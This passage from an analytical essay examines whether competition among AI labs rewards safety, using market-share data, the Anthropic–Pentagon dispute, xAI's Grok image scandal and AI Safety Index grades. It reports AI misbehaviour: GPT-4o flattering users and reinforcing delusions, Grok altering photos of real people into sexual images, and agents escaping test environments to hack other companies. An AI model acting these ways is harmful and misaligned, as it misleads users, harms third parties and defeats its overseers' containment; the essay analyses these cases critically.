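where *s* is its current share, *g* is the yearly growth in the capability of the models on offer, and θ measures buyers' sensitivity to capability. For programming, θ is about 3 and *g* is about 1. A version with a small share then loses nearly 6 percent of it every week, or half in about 12 weeks. The observed figure for programming is nine weeks. In role-play it is 29, and in translation the share does not decline at all.

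Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* has to assume γ, the response of market share to a lead, and this θ is close to a measurement of it. On OpenRouter, a lead of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share relative to the alternatives by about 15 overall, about 20 for programming, and less than 2 for trivia. If these estimates are roughly right, the pressure to race comes mainly from programmers. They account for half of the traffic on OpenRouter, and engineering departments as a whole account for 72 percent of the classified AI spending in Ramp's October data.

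However, OpenRouter's users can switch models unusually easily, by editing one string of text. Even so, they take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment to a new release. Zhang and colleagues expect large enterprises to move more slowly because these companies must first test a new model on their own work. Wang and colleagues report that many of OpenAI's enterprise customers were still using its older models because they worked well enough.

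### What a lost place costs

A lab's revenue is its share multiplied by the size of the market, so a lab that loses share still earns more as long as

market growth > old share ÷ new share

where growth is the factor by which the market has multiplied. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent between 2025 and 2026, so its revenue fell only if the market grew by less than a factor of 2.3. Menlo estimates that all enterprise spending on deploying AI, a wider category, grew by a factor of 5.4. If API spending kept pace, Google's API revenue more than doubled in the year it lost over half of its share. The smaller suppliers needed a factor of 2.4 and would have grown as a group as well.

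OpenAI's earlier decline looks similar. Menlo estimated the API market at $3.5 billion in late 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's share fell from 34 to 27 percent, which implies its revenue rose from about $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, even though it had lost first place. Wang and colleagues likewise found strong growth in spending on all three labs.

Market growth partly protects the revenue of individual model versions. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than it had near its launch. This figure understates the decline because it excludes versions that labs had already withdrawn, and because OpenRouter grew faster than the labs did. At the largest developers' rate of revenue growth, the fall would have been 67 to 78 percent.

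A lab is also worth more than the model version it is currently selling. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single version loses 96 percent of its value in a year, while the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses 40 to 50 percent. A lab that loses the lead will lose some growth if it releases a good successor a few months later, but if it has no successor ready, it will lose nearly all its revenue from customers like OpenRouter's.

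Slower growth still means lost revenue. If Google had kept its 21 percent share, its API revenue in 2026 would have been more than twice as high. A lab that bought computing power expecting to hold its share could lose money even as its sales rose, and its managers may react to missed business as strongly as to a fall in sales.

The reputation condition assumed that a displaced lab permanently loses all future profit. Spread evenly over the year, Google's share fell by about 19 percent per quarter, which is a high rate of displacement in that condition. But a market that grows 5.4-fold in a year grows by about 52 percent per quarter, so Google's sales would have risen by about 23 percent per quarter despite its falling share. As long as sales keep rising like this, a lab that loses its place has more future business to protect each quarter, and its incentive to take care does not shrink as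 the simple condition predicts.

The market's rapid growth may not last. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 percent in October 2026, or about 5 percent per quarter. At that pace, the sales of a lab losing share as fast as Google did would shrink by about 15 percent per quarter, and by nearly half within a year.

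## Competition on capability and on reliability

Losing customers gives a lab a reason to be more careful only if those customers left because the lab was careless. Menlo Ventures has asked American businesses why they change models, and its findings from 2024 and 2025 seem to conflict.

### Why buyers say they switch

Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024) surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees. They most often cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model (46 percent), followed by price (44), performance (42) and expanded capabilities (41). Nine months later, Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders who build AI applications and concluded that "performance drives decisions". These builders moved to the strongest model even when older ones had become ten times cheaper. Within a month of Claude 4's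 release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83 to 16 percent.

It is safer to say that the four reasons were about equally common in 2024 than to rank them. The four percentages add up to 173, so respondents could give several reasons. With 600 answers, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, and more if only companies that had switched answered. Answers also depended heavily on the question, since only 1 percent of the same respondents mentioned price as a concern when choosing AI applications.

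"Security and safety" also combines very different concerns. A company worried about leaking its contracts would choose the same answer as one worried that a chatbot will give dangerous advice. In the same survey, companies cited data privacy in 21 percent of failed trial projects and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in 15 percent. Both problems hurt the buyer, and nothing in the published results suggests that buyers were considering harm to other people.

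Even so, buyers may be sincere about their stated priorities when their purchases seem to contradict them. Suppose a bank rejects any model that fails its security review, then buys the most capable of the rest. If every leading lab passes, the bank will follow capability each time it switches, but its managers can still truthfully say that security comes first. An economist studying the bank's purchases would see no effect of security until a lab failed the review and lost all of the bank's business.

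The survey of 100 large companies by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. In January 2026, about 80 percent were comfortable using models hosted directly by the labs, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. As more buyers consider the leading labs secure enough, fewer choose between them on security. A lab then has a strong reason to pass buyers' reviews but little reason to exceed their requirements. Reviews also cover what matters to the buyer, such as where its data go, and few would cover harm to third parties.

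Buyers can also relax a minimum requirement. In mid-2025, Menlo attributed the slow adoption of open-source models partly to companies' reluctance to use Chinese firms' APIs. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89 percent of American companies' spending on open-source models, according to a Chinese news report on Menlo's latest survey (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Buyers may have relaxed their standards or met them another way, for example by running the models on their own servers.

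### Capability, price and reliability in 2026

Surveys from 2026 mostly confirm that capability matters. Executives told Wang and colleagues that they had adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because of rapid gains in capability, and 75 percent of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models. Menlo Ventures concluded in 2026 that "money follows capability", at least "for now". Closed models still handled most of the tokens, even though they cost American companies an average of $0.70 per million, compared with $0.13 for open-source models.

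Price may be becoming more important. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 23 percent of companies considered token prices when choosing AI infrastructure in September, up from 11 percent in August, though the increase may partly reflect a change in who answered. In the August survey of AI agents reported by Marshall, the most common worry about letting a model supplier control a company's agents was inflexibility across models and tools, at 28 percent. Another 16 percent named lock-in. These buyers want to be able to switch suppliers, whether because a lab has been careless or because another has a better model.

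Reliability wins business in some parts of the market for applications built on the labs' models. Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that established software companies kept their position in IT and data science, where customers valued reliability and deep integration more than speed. Menlo's 2026 report shows their share rising to 91 percent of the IT market and 88 percent of the data science market.

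In finance software, by contrast, Tully and colleagues explain that demands for accuracy slowed established suppliers such as Intuit's QuickBooks, allowing startups to take 91 percent of AI spending in finance and operations. That spending was still small, and the startups may have been accurate as well as fast. But a supplier that takes time to meet a high standard can lose customers before they can compare its accuracy with its competitors'.

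### GPT-4o, withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is an example of how a lab responds to millions of individual users, who do not carry out security reviews. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

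The fault came partly from an attempt to please customers. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to score higher. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update, including this signal, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

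Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the trial users' reaction, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fixing the fault took little effort because anyone could notice the flattery in an ordinary conversation and OpenAI had a working replacement ready.

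It is less clear that competition caused the correction. Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter one published that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions rivals or departing customers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a monopolist facing the same public embarrassment might have acted just as quickly.

Competition for users' approval could also have encouraged the fault. For flattery, *q* in the reputation condition (the chance that a lapse drives customers away) may in effect start below zero, because trial users liked the worse model. OpenAI promised to give less weight to immediate approval and more to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when trial users like the model.

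Some of the harm from flattery takes much longer to appear, and someone harmed this way may be among the product's most satisfied users for months. Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief* on the episode in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's explanations, cites similar accounts in *Rolling Stone* of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. These cases began before the April update, and the commentary acknowledges that nobody knows how common they are.

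In August 2025 users pushed OpenAI in the other direction. OpenAI released GPT-5, which it presented as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored model was not the April version, but customers had demanded its return even though GPT-4o's tendency to flatter was public knowledge by then.

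The protesters' success shows that OpenAI could respond to users within days, whether they wanted a fault removed or a faulty model restored. It does not prove that customers want flattery, since the protesters were not a representative sample and some probably wanted GPT-4o for its writing style or because they had built routines around it. The August episode resembles how S&P eased its rating standards after it lost business.

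### How businesses and their suppliers share the work of safety

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product, and that company also has a reputation to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses add their own safety training and compete for customers.

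Accidents raise a business's costs through lost reputation or fines. Tsoy writes its cost per unit sold as

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the supplier's safety training data and *k* is the data that the business adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general data suit the business's task less well than its own. The cost of accidents is set by *b*, and β measures how quickly more data reduce it. The business adds data until the total *k* + *n*^ρ reaches

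(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and *A* measures how much profit the business loses when its unit cost rises. Competition affects safety through *A*. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents can sell more cheaply and take customers from the others. The industry as a whole gains nothing from customers who merely change agencies, so each business invests more in safety than would maximise everyone's joint profit.

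Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a market of fixed size, with β at 1 and products that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). It scales the levels so that two competing businesses choose 100, and assumes the supplier provides less than the levels shown.

| Competing businesses | Safety level each one chooses | Level that maximises joint profit |
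|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

With ten businesses, each invests twice as much in safety as would be best for joint profit, but a third less than it would with only one competitor. Extra competitors reduce each business's sales and profits, so preventing accidents is worth less to it. Competition therefore raises safety investment above what the same businesses would choose if they coordinated, but not above what each would choose in a market with fewer competitors.

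The supplier pays for all of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has enough bargaining power to capture half of the gain from each business, and ρ is 0.5. If it charges a subscription, it provides about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit. If it charges by the token and has five customers, it provides about 18 percent. The businesses would collectively gain if they paid for more, but they can't arrange this because they negotiate separately.

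In this example, the supplier's low spending makes safety more expensive, because several businesses repeat work that the supplier could have done once. The final products are no less safe, because each business adds enough data to reach its own preferred level. If the supplier has so many customers that they add no data themselves, the supplier alone determines how safe the products are, and it may choose a level above or below the one that maximises joint profit.

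The main version of Tsoy's model has only one supplier, so it cannot describe labs changing rank. In an appendix, Tsoy considers several suppliers and concludes that competition among them would lower their fees and leave safety investment unchanged. A business with a better alternative can bargain for a lower fee, but an extra unit of safety data is worth as much to it as before. However, this extension leaves out the race to release better models, which is the main reason to expect competition between labs to reduce safety.

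The model also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Harm to strangers affects a business's choices only if it leads to fines or damages the business's reputation. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for the safety of either the supplier's AI model or the final product never lowers total safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market, although a strict minimum could drive the supplier out.

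### Whether competition has improved alignment

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition has improved alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. His evidence comes from Petri, an auditing agent that draws other models into long, realistic scenarios and tries to elicit deception, sycophancy, sabotage or help with misuse. A separate model scores the results. During 2025, misalignment scores fell substantially at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress. Rinehart attributes this to the pressure to release better models, which gave labs a strong incentive to build better alignment tools.

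Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping development to avoid danger also stops the learning that would reduce it. Rinehart accepts that the learning may not advance as fast as capability.

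Falling scores are evidence of progress, but they do not show that competition caused it. Rinehart describes xAI as "a different story altogether", though it competes in the same market, so competition cannot be enough by itself. Another possible reason for the improvement, according to Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is that researchers finally had a measure to optimise. Relying on a measure can leave other faults undetected. OpenAI's standard tests of GPT-4o's behaviour looked good before the April update because none of them measured the fault.

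The case for Rinehart's view is probably getting stronger as customers give models more independence. Agents now account for 80 percent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, according to Menlo's 2026 figures. A company that lets an agent edit its software or handle its accounts will be the first harmed if the agent lies about its work or sabotages it, so it has good commercial reasons to want an aligned model. A lab that offers one may win its business.

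How far this goes depends on the kind of failure.

| Failure | Who is harmed | When customers notice | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages, obvious false answers, disclosed data leaks | The buyer | Soon | Rewards labs that prevent or fix them |
| Flattery, reinforced delusions, hidden flaws in software | The buyer or user | After weeks or years | Weak at first, and may reward the fault |
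| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Mostly outsiders | Perhaps never | Little reward for prevention, and some for looser safeguards |

Rinehart's argument is strongest for outages, false answers and data leaks. Customers who notice these problems can switch to another lab, and the correction Wildavsky described can happen quickly. A hidden flaw in software that a model wrote may not cause trouble until the customer has changed models several times, and by then it may be hard to tell which lab was responsible.

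A fall in the overall misalignment score is weak evidence of how commercial incentives affect harm to outsiders, because Petri tests for both misuse and behaviour that hurts the buyer. A model that obeys a criminal serves that customer well, even if it harms other people. Learning from mistakes is also a poor strategy when a single mistake could cause harm too large to survive.

OpenAI's release process does not fit this sorting, however. By its account of the April episode, the safety tests that could block a release were then aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, and it checked potential frontier models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. If pressure from buyers had decided which tests mattered most, one would expect the hallucination and deception tests to have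 counted for more in release decisions than the misuse tests. The misuse tests must have had other support, such as the company's published policies, its staff's convictions or fear of regulation. They would need that support most when a test could delay a model that customers were waiting for.

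## Whether customers reward safer conduct: Anthropic's Pentagon dispute and xAI's growth

Customers have no commercial reason to leave a lab that harms only strangers, but some may leave on principle. Two cases from 2026 give some evidence of how many do. Anthropic lost the US military as a customer because it would not drop two limits on the use of its models, but members of the public rushed to download its app. xAI gained customers despite a scandal over sexualised images and a failing grade for safety.

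### The customer that wanted fewer limits

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US government's classified networks since June 2024 and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

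The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would label the company a supply chain risk. According to Anthropic, the government had never publicly applied that label to an American company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified networks.

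The Pentagon, the largest single buyer discussed here, punished Anthropic for being too strict. It behaved much like a New York car owner looking for a lenient emissions test, because it knew which safeguards it objected to and found another supplier the same day. Its officials would reject that comparison, since they argued that relying on Claude was itself a danger to national security.

Having a better model protected Anthropic from being replaced only briefly. In late March, insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that rival models might need months to come close to Claude for military work. By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to its statement quoted in Fortune (2026).

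### What users did

Many individual users sided with Anthropic. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, the day after the break, Americans removed the ChatGPT app about four times as often as on Friday. Over the first four days, removals averaged three times the previous month's level. Its one-star reviews rose almost ninefold on the Saturday. Claude reached first place in Apple's American chart of free apps that day, and on 2 March its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

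These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday 2 March, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3 percent and Claude's by 10 percent, so ChatGPT added about 18 times as many users. ChatGPT's American audience fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, but it was only about 2 percent smaller than on the Saturday before.

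The estimates also conflict. Lee reports that ChatGPT's American downloads fell 5 percent on Sunday 1 March, while Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites figures from another data company, Similarweb, showing a rise of almost 4 percent. Both sources show a jump in Claude's downloads, so Claude's gain is better established than ChatGPT's loss.

The protest changed OpenAI's conduct. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI then amended the contract to bar domestic surveillance, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Critics thought the agreement still left broad room for military use. Even so, users who faced no direct harm from the contract had won a concession for people who might. ChatGPT was losing only a small part of its audience at the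 time, so a lab may respond to the threat of departures long before many customers have left.

### How long the gain lasted

Claude held first place in the chart for little more than a week. TBPN Digest (2026) reported on 9 March that ChatGPT was back on top. App charts mostly reflect new downloads, but a lab benefits from people who keep using its product. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from Apptopia, another app-data company, gives shares of daily users among the seven leading US chatbot apps. The table combines its March figures with those from the April and May editions.

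| Share of US daily users (%) | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5 | about 4 | 10 | 13.1 |
| ChatGPT | 45.3 | 42 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini (Google) | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 |

Claude's share was still growing in April, long after the app had lost first place. Worldwide downloads peaked that month at about 20 million and fell to 18 million in May, according to Appfigures' *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, but May was the app's best month for revenue, at an estimated $92 million. Many of the people who started using the app in the spring evidently kept using it, and some of them paid for it.

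It is much less certain that they came because of the dispute, since the monthly figures show no clear shift when it happened. Claude's share multiplied by roughly two and a half in both February and March, though only the last day of February came after the break with the Pentagon. ChatGPT lost 3.3 points in each of those months, but it had already fallen from 57 to 42 percent between August and February. The main beneficiary of that earlier decline was Gemini, whose maker had no dispute with the Pentagon.

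Anthropic had also started advertising to the public. During the Super Bowl on 8 February, it presented Claude as an assistant without ads, just after OpenAI had decided to put ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's chart on 28 January and 42nd on the day of the game, and 9to5Mac dates its first appearance in the top ten to 13 February. The January and later positions come from Lee and from an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*. The app was also improving, and churn, the proportion of users who gave it up, had dropped from 55 percent in August to 36 percent in February.

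Apptopia concluded in March that Claude's success was largely due to a better product and campaigns for new installations, and not necessarily to support for Anthropic's stand. It reached that conclusion before the March figures, which show Claude's largest gain in points up to then. A young app's growth usually slows as its audience expands, so the dispute may have kept Claude growing faster than advertising alone could have sustained. Anthropic had also made switching easier by letting new users import their saved memory from another assistant. The available figures do not separate the effects of these causes.

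Users responded to a conflict that was easy to follow because one lab refused and another accepted on the same day. Digiday points out that Anthropic loosened its own safety policy that same week, which drew far less public attention. Anthropic was also still doing military work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, later criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its models and a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the US campaign against Iran. The users who downloaded Claude in February rewarded a visible act of restraint, and probably few of them had compared the two labs' testing or security.

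### What the refusal cost

Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the supply chain label could have cost it far more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's action as a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. Anthropic argued that the law allowed the department to restrict only the use of Claude on department contracts. The difference matters because many large American companies do some defence work.

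Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", an estimate that accounted for how likely each customer was to read the ban broadly. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*, which quotes the testimony, reports that hundreds of millions of this was tied directly to Defense Department work. The insiders who spoke to Axios expected a loss of tens of billions over the coming years. Rao had reason to stress the damage, since Anthropic was asking the courts for relief. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. called the financial risk "relatively contained", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

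The dispute was still in the courts in the autumn. Anthropic had sued in two places because the department used two separate legal grounds. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough grounds to consider further use of Claude a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its October prospectus, it warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk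 factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

The figures on business customers show little sign of such losses. Digiday cites Ramp data in which 56 percent of organisations that used a generative AI supplier in March 2026 used Anthropic, while 84 percent used OpenAI. Kharazian's October figures imply shares of about 79 percent for Anthropic and 71 percent for OpenAI among businesses that paid for AI. Ramp may have calculated the two sets of figures differently, but a change this large is hard to reconcile with customers leaving Anthropic in large numbers. Menlo Ventures also estimates that Anthropic's share of spending rose in 2026. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the label, particularly among defence contractors.

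As a rough estimate, suppose a quarter of the app's $92 million revenue in May came from users attracted by the dispute. That would be $23 million a month before the app stores' commission, enough to replace the full value of the Pentagon contract in about nine months. Recovering a loss of $2 billion at that rate would take more than seven years. Digiday suggested that the forgone $200 million might prove the best marketing spending in Silicon Valley for years. That is plausible if Anthropic lost only the contract, but would be much less plausible if the label had cost the company as much as Rao feared.

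The case therefore creates mixed incentives for labs. Consumers may reward a lab for refusing a powerful buyer, but that buyer may retaliate in ways ordinary customers can't. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm loses customers when it cheats them, whereas Anthropic risked losing customers who had no complaint, because the government had told some of them to leave.

### Grok's images and xAI's new customers

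From late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X got Grok, xAI's assistant, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. The people pictured were often not xAI customers, which makes this a clear case of external harm. The harm was also highly visible because Grok posted many of the images publicly.

Users as a group did not punish xAI. Apptopia found that Grok's share of American daily users rose steadily from 12 percent in August 2025 to more than 15 percent in February 2026, while its worldwide share rose from 4 to 6 percent. Churn fell by seven percentage points, and the average daily user's time in the app grew from under 14 minutes to nearly 22. Some people surely left in disgust, but more joined than left. Growth may have become less regular afterwards, since in May Apptopia named only Gemini and Claude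 as apps that had grown consistently during 2026.

The most visible pressure came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations. X at first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people after the first governments had acted. Advertisers' response is harder to determine. They buy space on X and could have cut their spending even as Grok's audience grew, so usage figures can't show whether they did.

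Users seem not to have punished xAI for harming actual people, which is odd because they had punished OpenAI for a contract whose harms were still hypothetical. One likely reason is that people come to Grok largely through X, and those who object to Musk's looser approach to content had probably already gone elsewhere. Some users also wanted the feature, and a safeguard that protected the women in the photographs would have made Grok less useful to them by blocking their requests.

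Businesses have more to lose from a supplier's bad reputation, but they too were buying more from xAI by the autumn. Kharazian reports that 6.3 percent of Ramp's business customers paid SpaceXAI (Ramp's name for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) in October 2026. That was up 2.2 percentage points from September, an increase of about half. Kharazian credits a strong coding product and a popular agent, and expects xAI to become a third serious competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic.

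xAI started from a low base, and seven times as many businesses still paid Anthropic. If Ramp began counting Cursor's customers as xAI's after SpaceX bought the coding tool, part of the jump reflects that change. Most of the real growth probably came from businesses that added xAI to their existing AI suppliers. The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only one percentage point in October, less than half of xAI's gain, and neither of the two leading labs had a net loss of customers. A business can add xAI without deciding that it is as careful as the labs it already pays.

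### How the AI Safety Index grades a lab

The claim that xAI's safety practices worsened while it grew rests mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from safety benchmark scores to the quality of a company's whistleblower policy. Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey.

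Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each only in the domains that matched their expertise. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against one another, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

A company receives the highest letter grade whose minimum its average reaches, so small changes can look large. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its average slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 required for a C+. One slightly stricter reviewer could account for that drop. xAI's average fell further, from 1.17 to 0.65, though it only narrowly missed the 0.7 required for a D-.

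xAI already had an F for current harms and existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). By the summer it had also dropped from D to F in governance, from C to D in information sharing, and by one step in both risk assessment and safety frameworks. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's rules set danger thresholds, but no procedure linked a breach of them to a decision about release.

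xAI's score fell partly because it did not return the survey, for the first time since the Index began. Answering the survey is an indicator under information sharing, and the answers give reviewers evidence for other domains. The institute relies mostly on what companies publish and cannot check their claims, so it may mistake a secretive company for a careless one. In the summer it also added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel, so scores from the two editions are not strictly comparable. These changes can hardly explain all of xAI's decline, since its letter grade for current harms did not change and other companies faced the same panel.

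### Grades and market shares compared

The table compares changes in the Index with changes in share. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the user shares from Apptopia and the business shares from Kharazian. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | US daily users, January to April 2026 (points) | Ramp businesses, October 2026 (points) |
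|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | +11.6 | +1.1 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | −7.2 | 0 |
| Google | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | about 0 | – |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | – | – |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | – | +2.2 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept nearly the same Index score, yet the changes in their shares of users ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of almost 12. Changes in the safety practices that the Index measures therefore don't explain those shifts. Among businesses, the lab whose score fell most gained the most customers in October.

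Customers might respond to a lab's level of safety rather than to changes in it. That would explain why Anthropic, which had the highest score in both editions, gained the most users, but not why OpenAI, which had the second highest, lost the most.

A statistical comparison of so few firms can't show much. User figures are available for only three, which can be ranked in six different orders, so even if their ranking by users had matched their ranking by score exactly, there would be a one in six chance of that happening by luck. With complete figures for all five, an exact match would happen by chance only once in 120, but a merely good match would still prove little. The data also cover different periods, with the user figures ending in April, the Index's evidence ending in June, and the business figures covering a single month in the autumn. Other factors could also have affected each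 company's figures, such as new models, advertising and, in Google's case, an assistant built into Android phones.

xAI's case alone shows that customers do not always desert a lab whose safety record is bad and getting worse, since xAI gained business customers. It might still have grown faster with a better record. Testing that would require something like a survey asking businesses that considered xAI and turned it down for their reasons.

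The comparison also tests what customers can see. A drop in the governance grade reflects matters such as whistleblower protection, which affect neither the answers a programmer gets from Grok nor the price. In the reputation condition, *q* for such matters is close to zero, and the October figures don't justify raising it.

### After agents escaped from test environments

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that news emerged in the summer of 2026 that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. This is a good candidate for a disclosed failure that should make business customers leave, because a business that lets agents work on its own systems might conclude that the product could harm it too.

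Customers did not leave in large numbers after the news. In October, two to three months later, the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points and the share paying OpenAI held steady. Spending on both labs' tokens grew slightly. In Menlo Ventures' September survey, each lab had a larger share of API spending than a year earlier.

These figures could miss a milder reaction. A customer that stopped using agents for sensitive work would still count as a paying customer, and new customers could have replaced any that left. Engineering teams' spending had fallen from its summer peak by October, which is consistent with some loss of confidence in coding agents. But Kharazian also reports that the average price per token dropped by 21 percent in a month, which is a simpler explanation.

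Customers also had little to gain by switching between the two leading labs. In Hörner's model, a disappointed customer can go to a rival with a clean record, but both labs had suffered the same kind of failure. Most of Anthropic's customers on Ramp were already paying OpenAI too. Businesses could still have turned to Google or xAI, or bought less AI, but the share of Ramp's businesses paying for AI rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and by another point in October.

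## What Google and OpenAI did when a rival pulled ahead

When a lab loses ground to a rival, the effect on safety depends on how its managers respond. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but some became public when Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 and OpenAI did the same in December 2025. A code red is an internal emergency that moves people and money to a threatened product. Journalists have also reported how much time OpenAI's testers had before several launches.

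### Google after ChatGPT

Google already had the technology to compete with ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. The next month, Grant and Metz of The New York Times described Google's own chatbot, LaMDA, as a possible rival. But Google had reasons to hold back. Chatbots mixed fact with fiction and could produce hate speech, which might damage a brand built over decades. They also gave people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue. Because Google had large profits and little fear of displacement, it had a lot to lose from a bad product.

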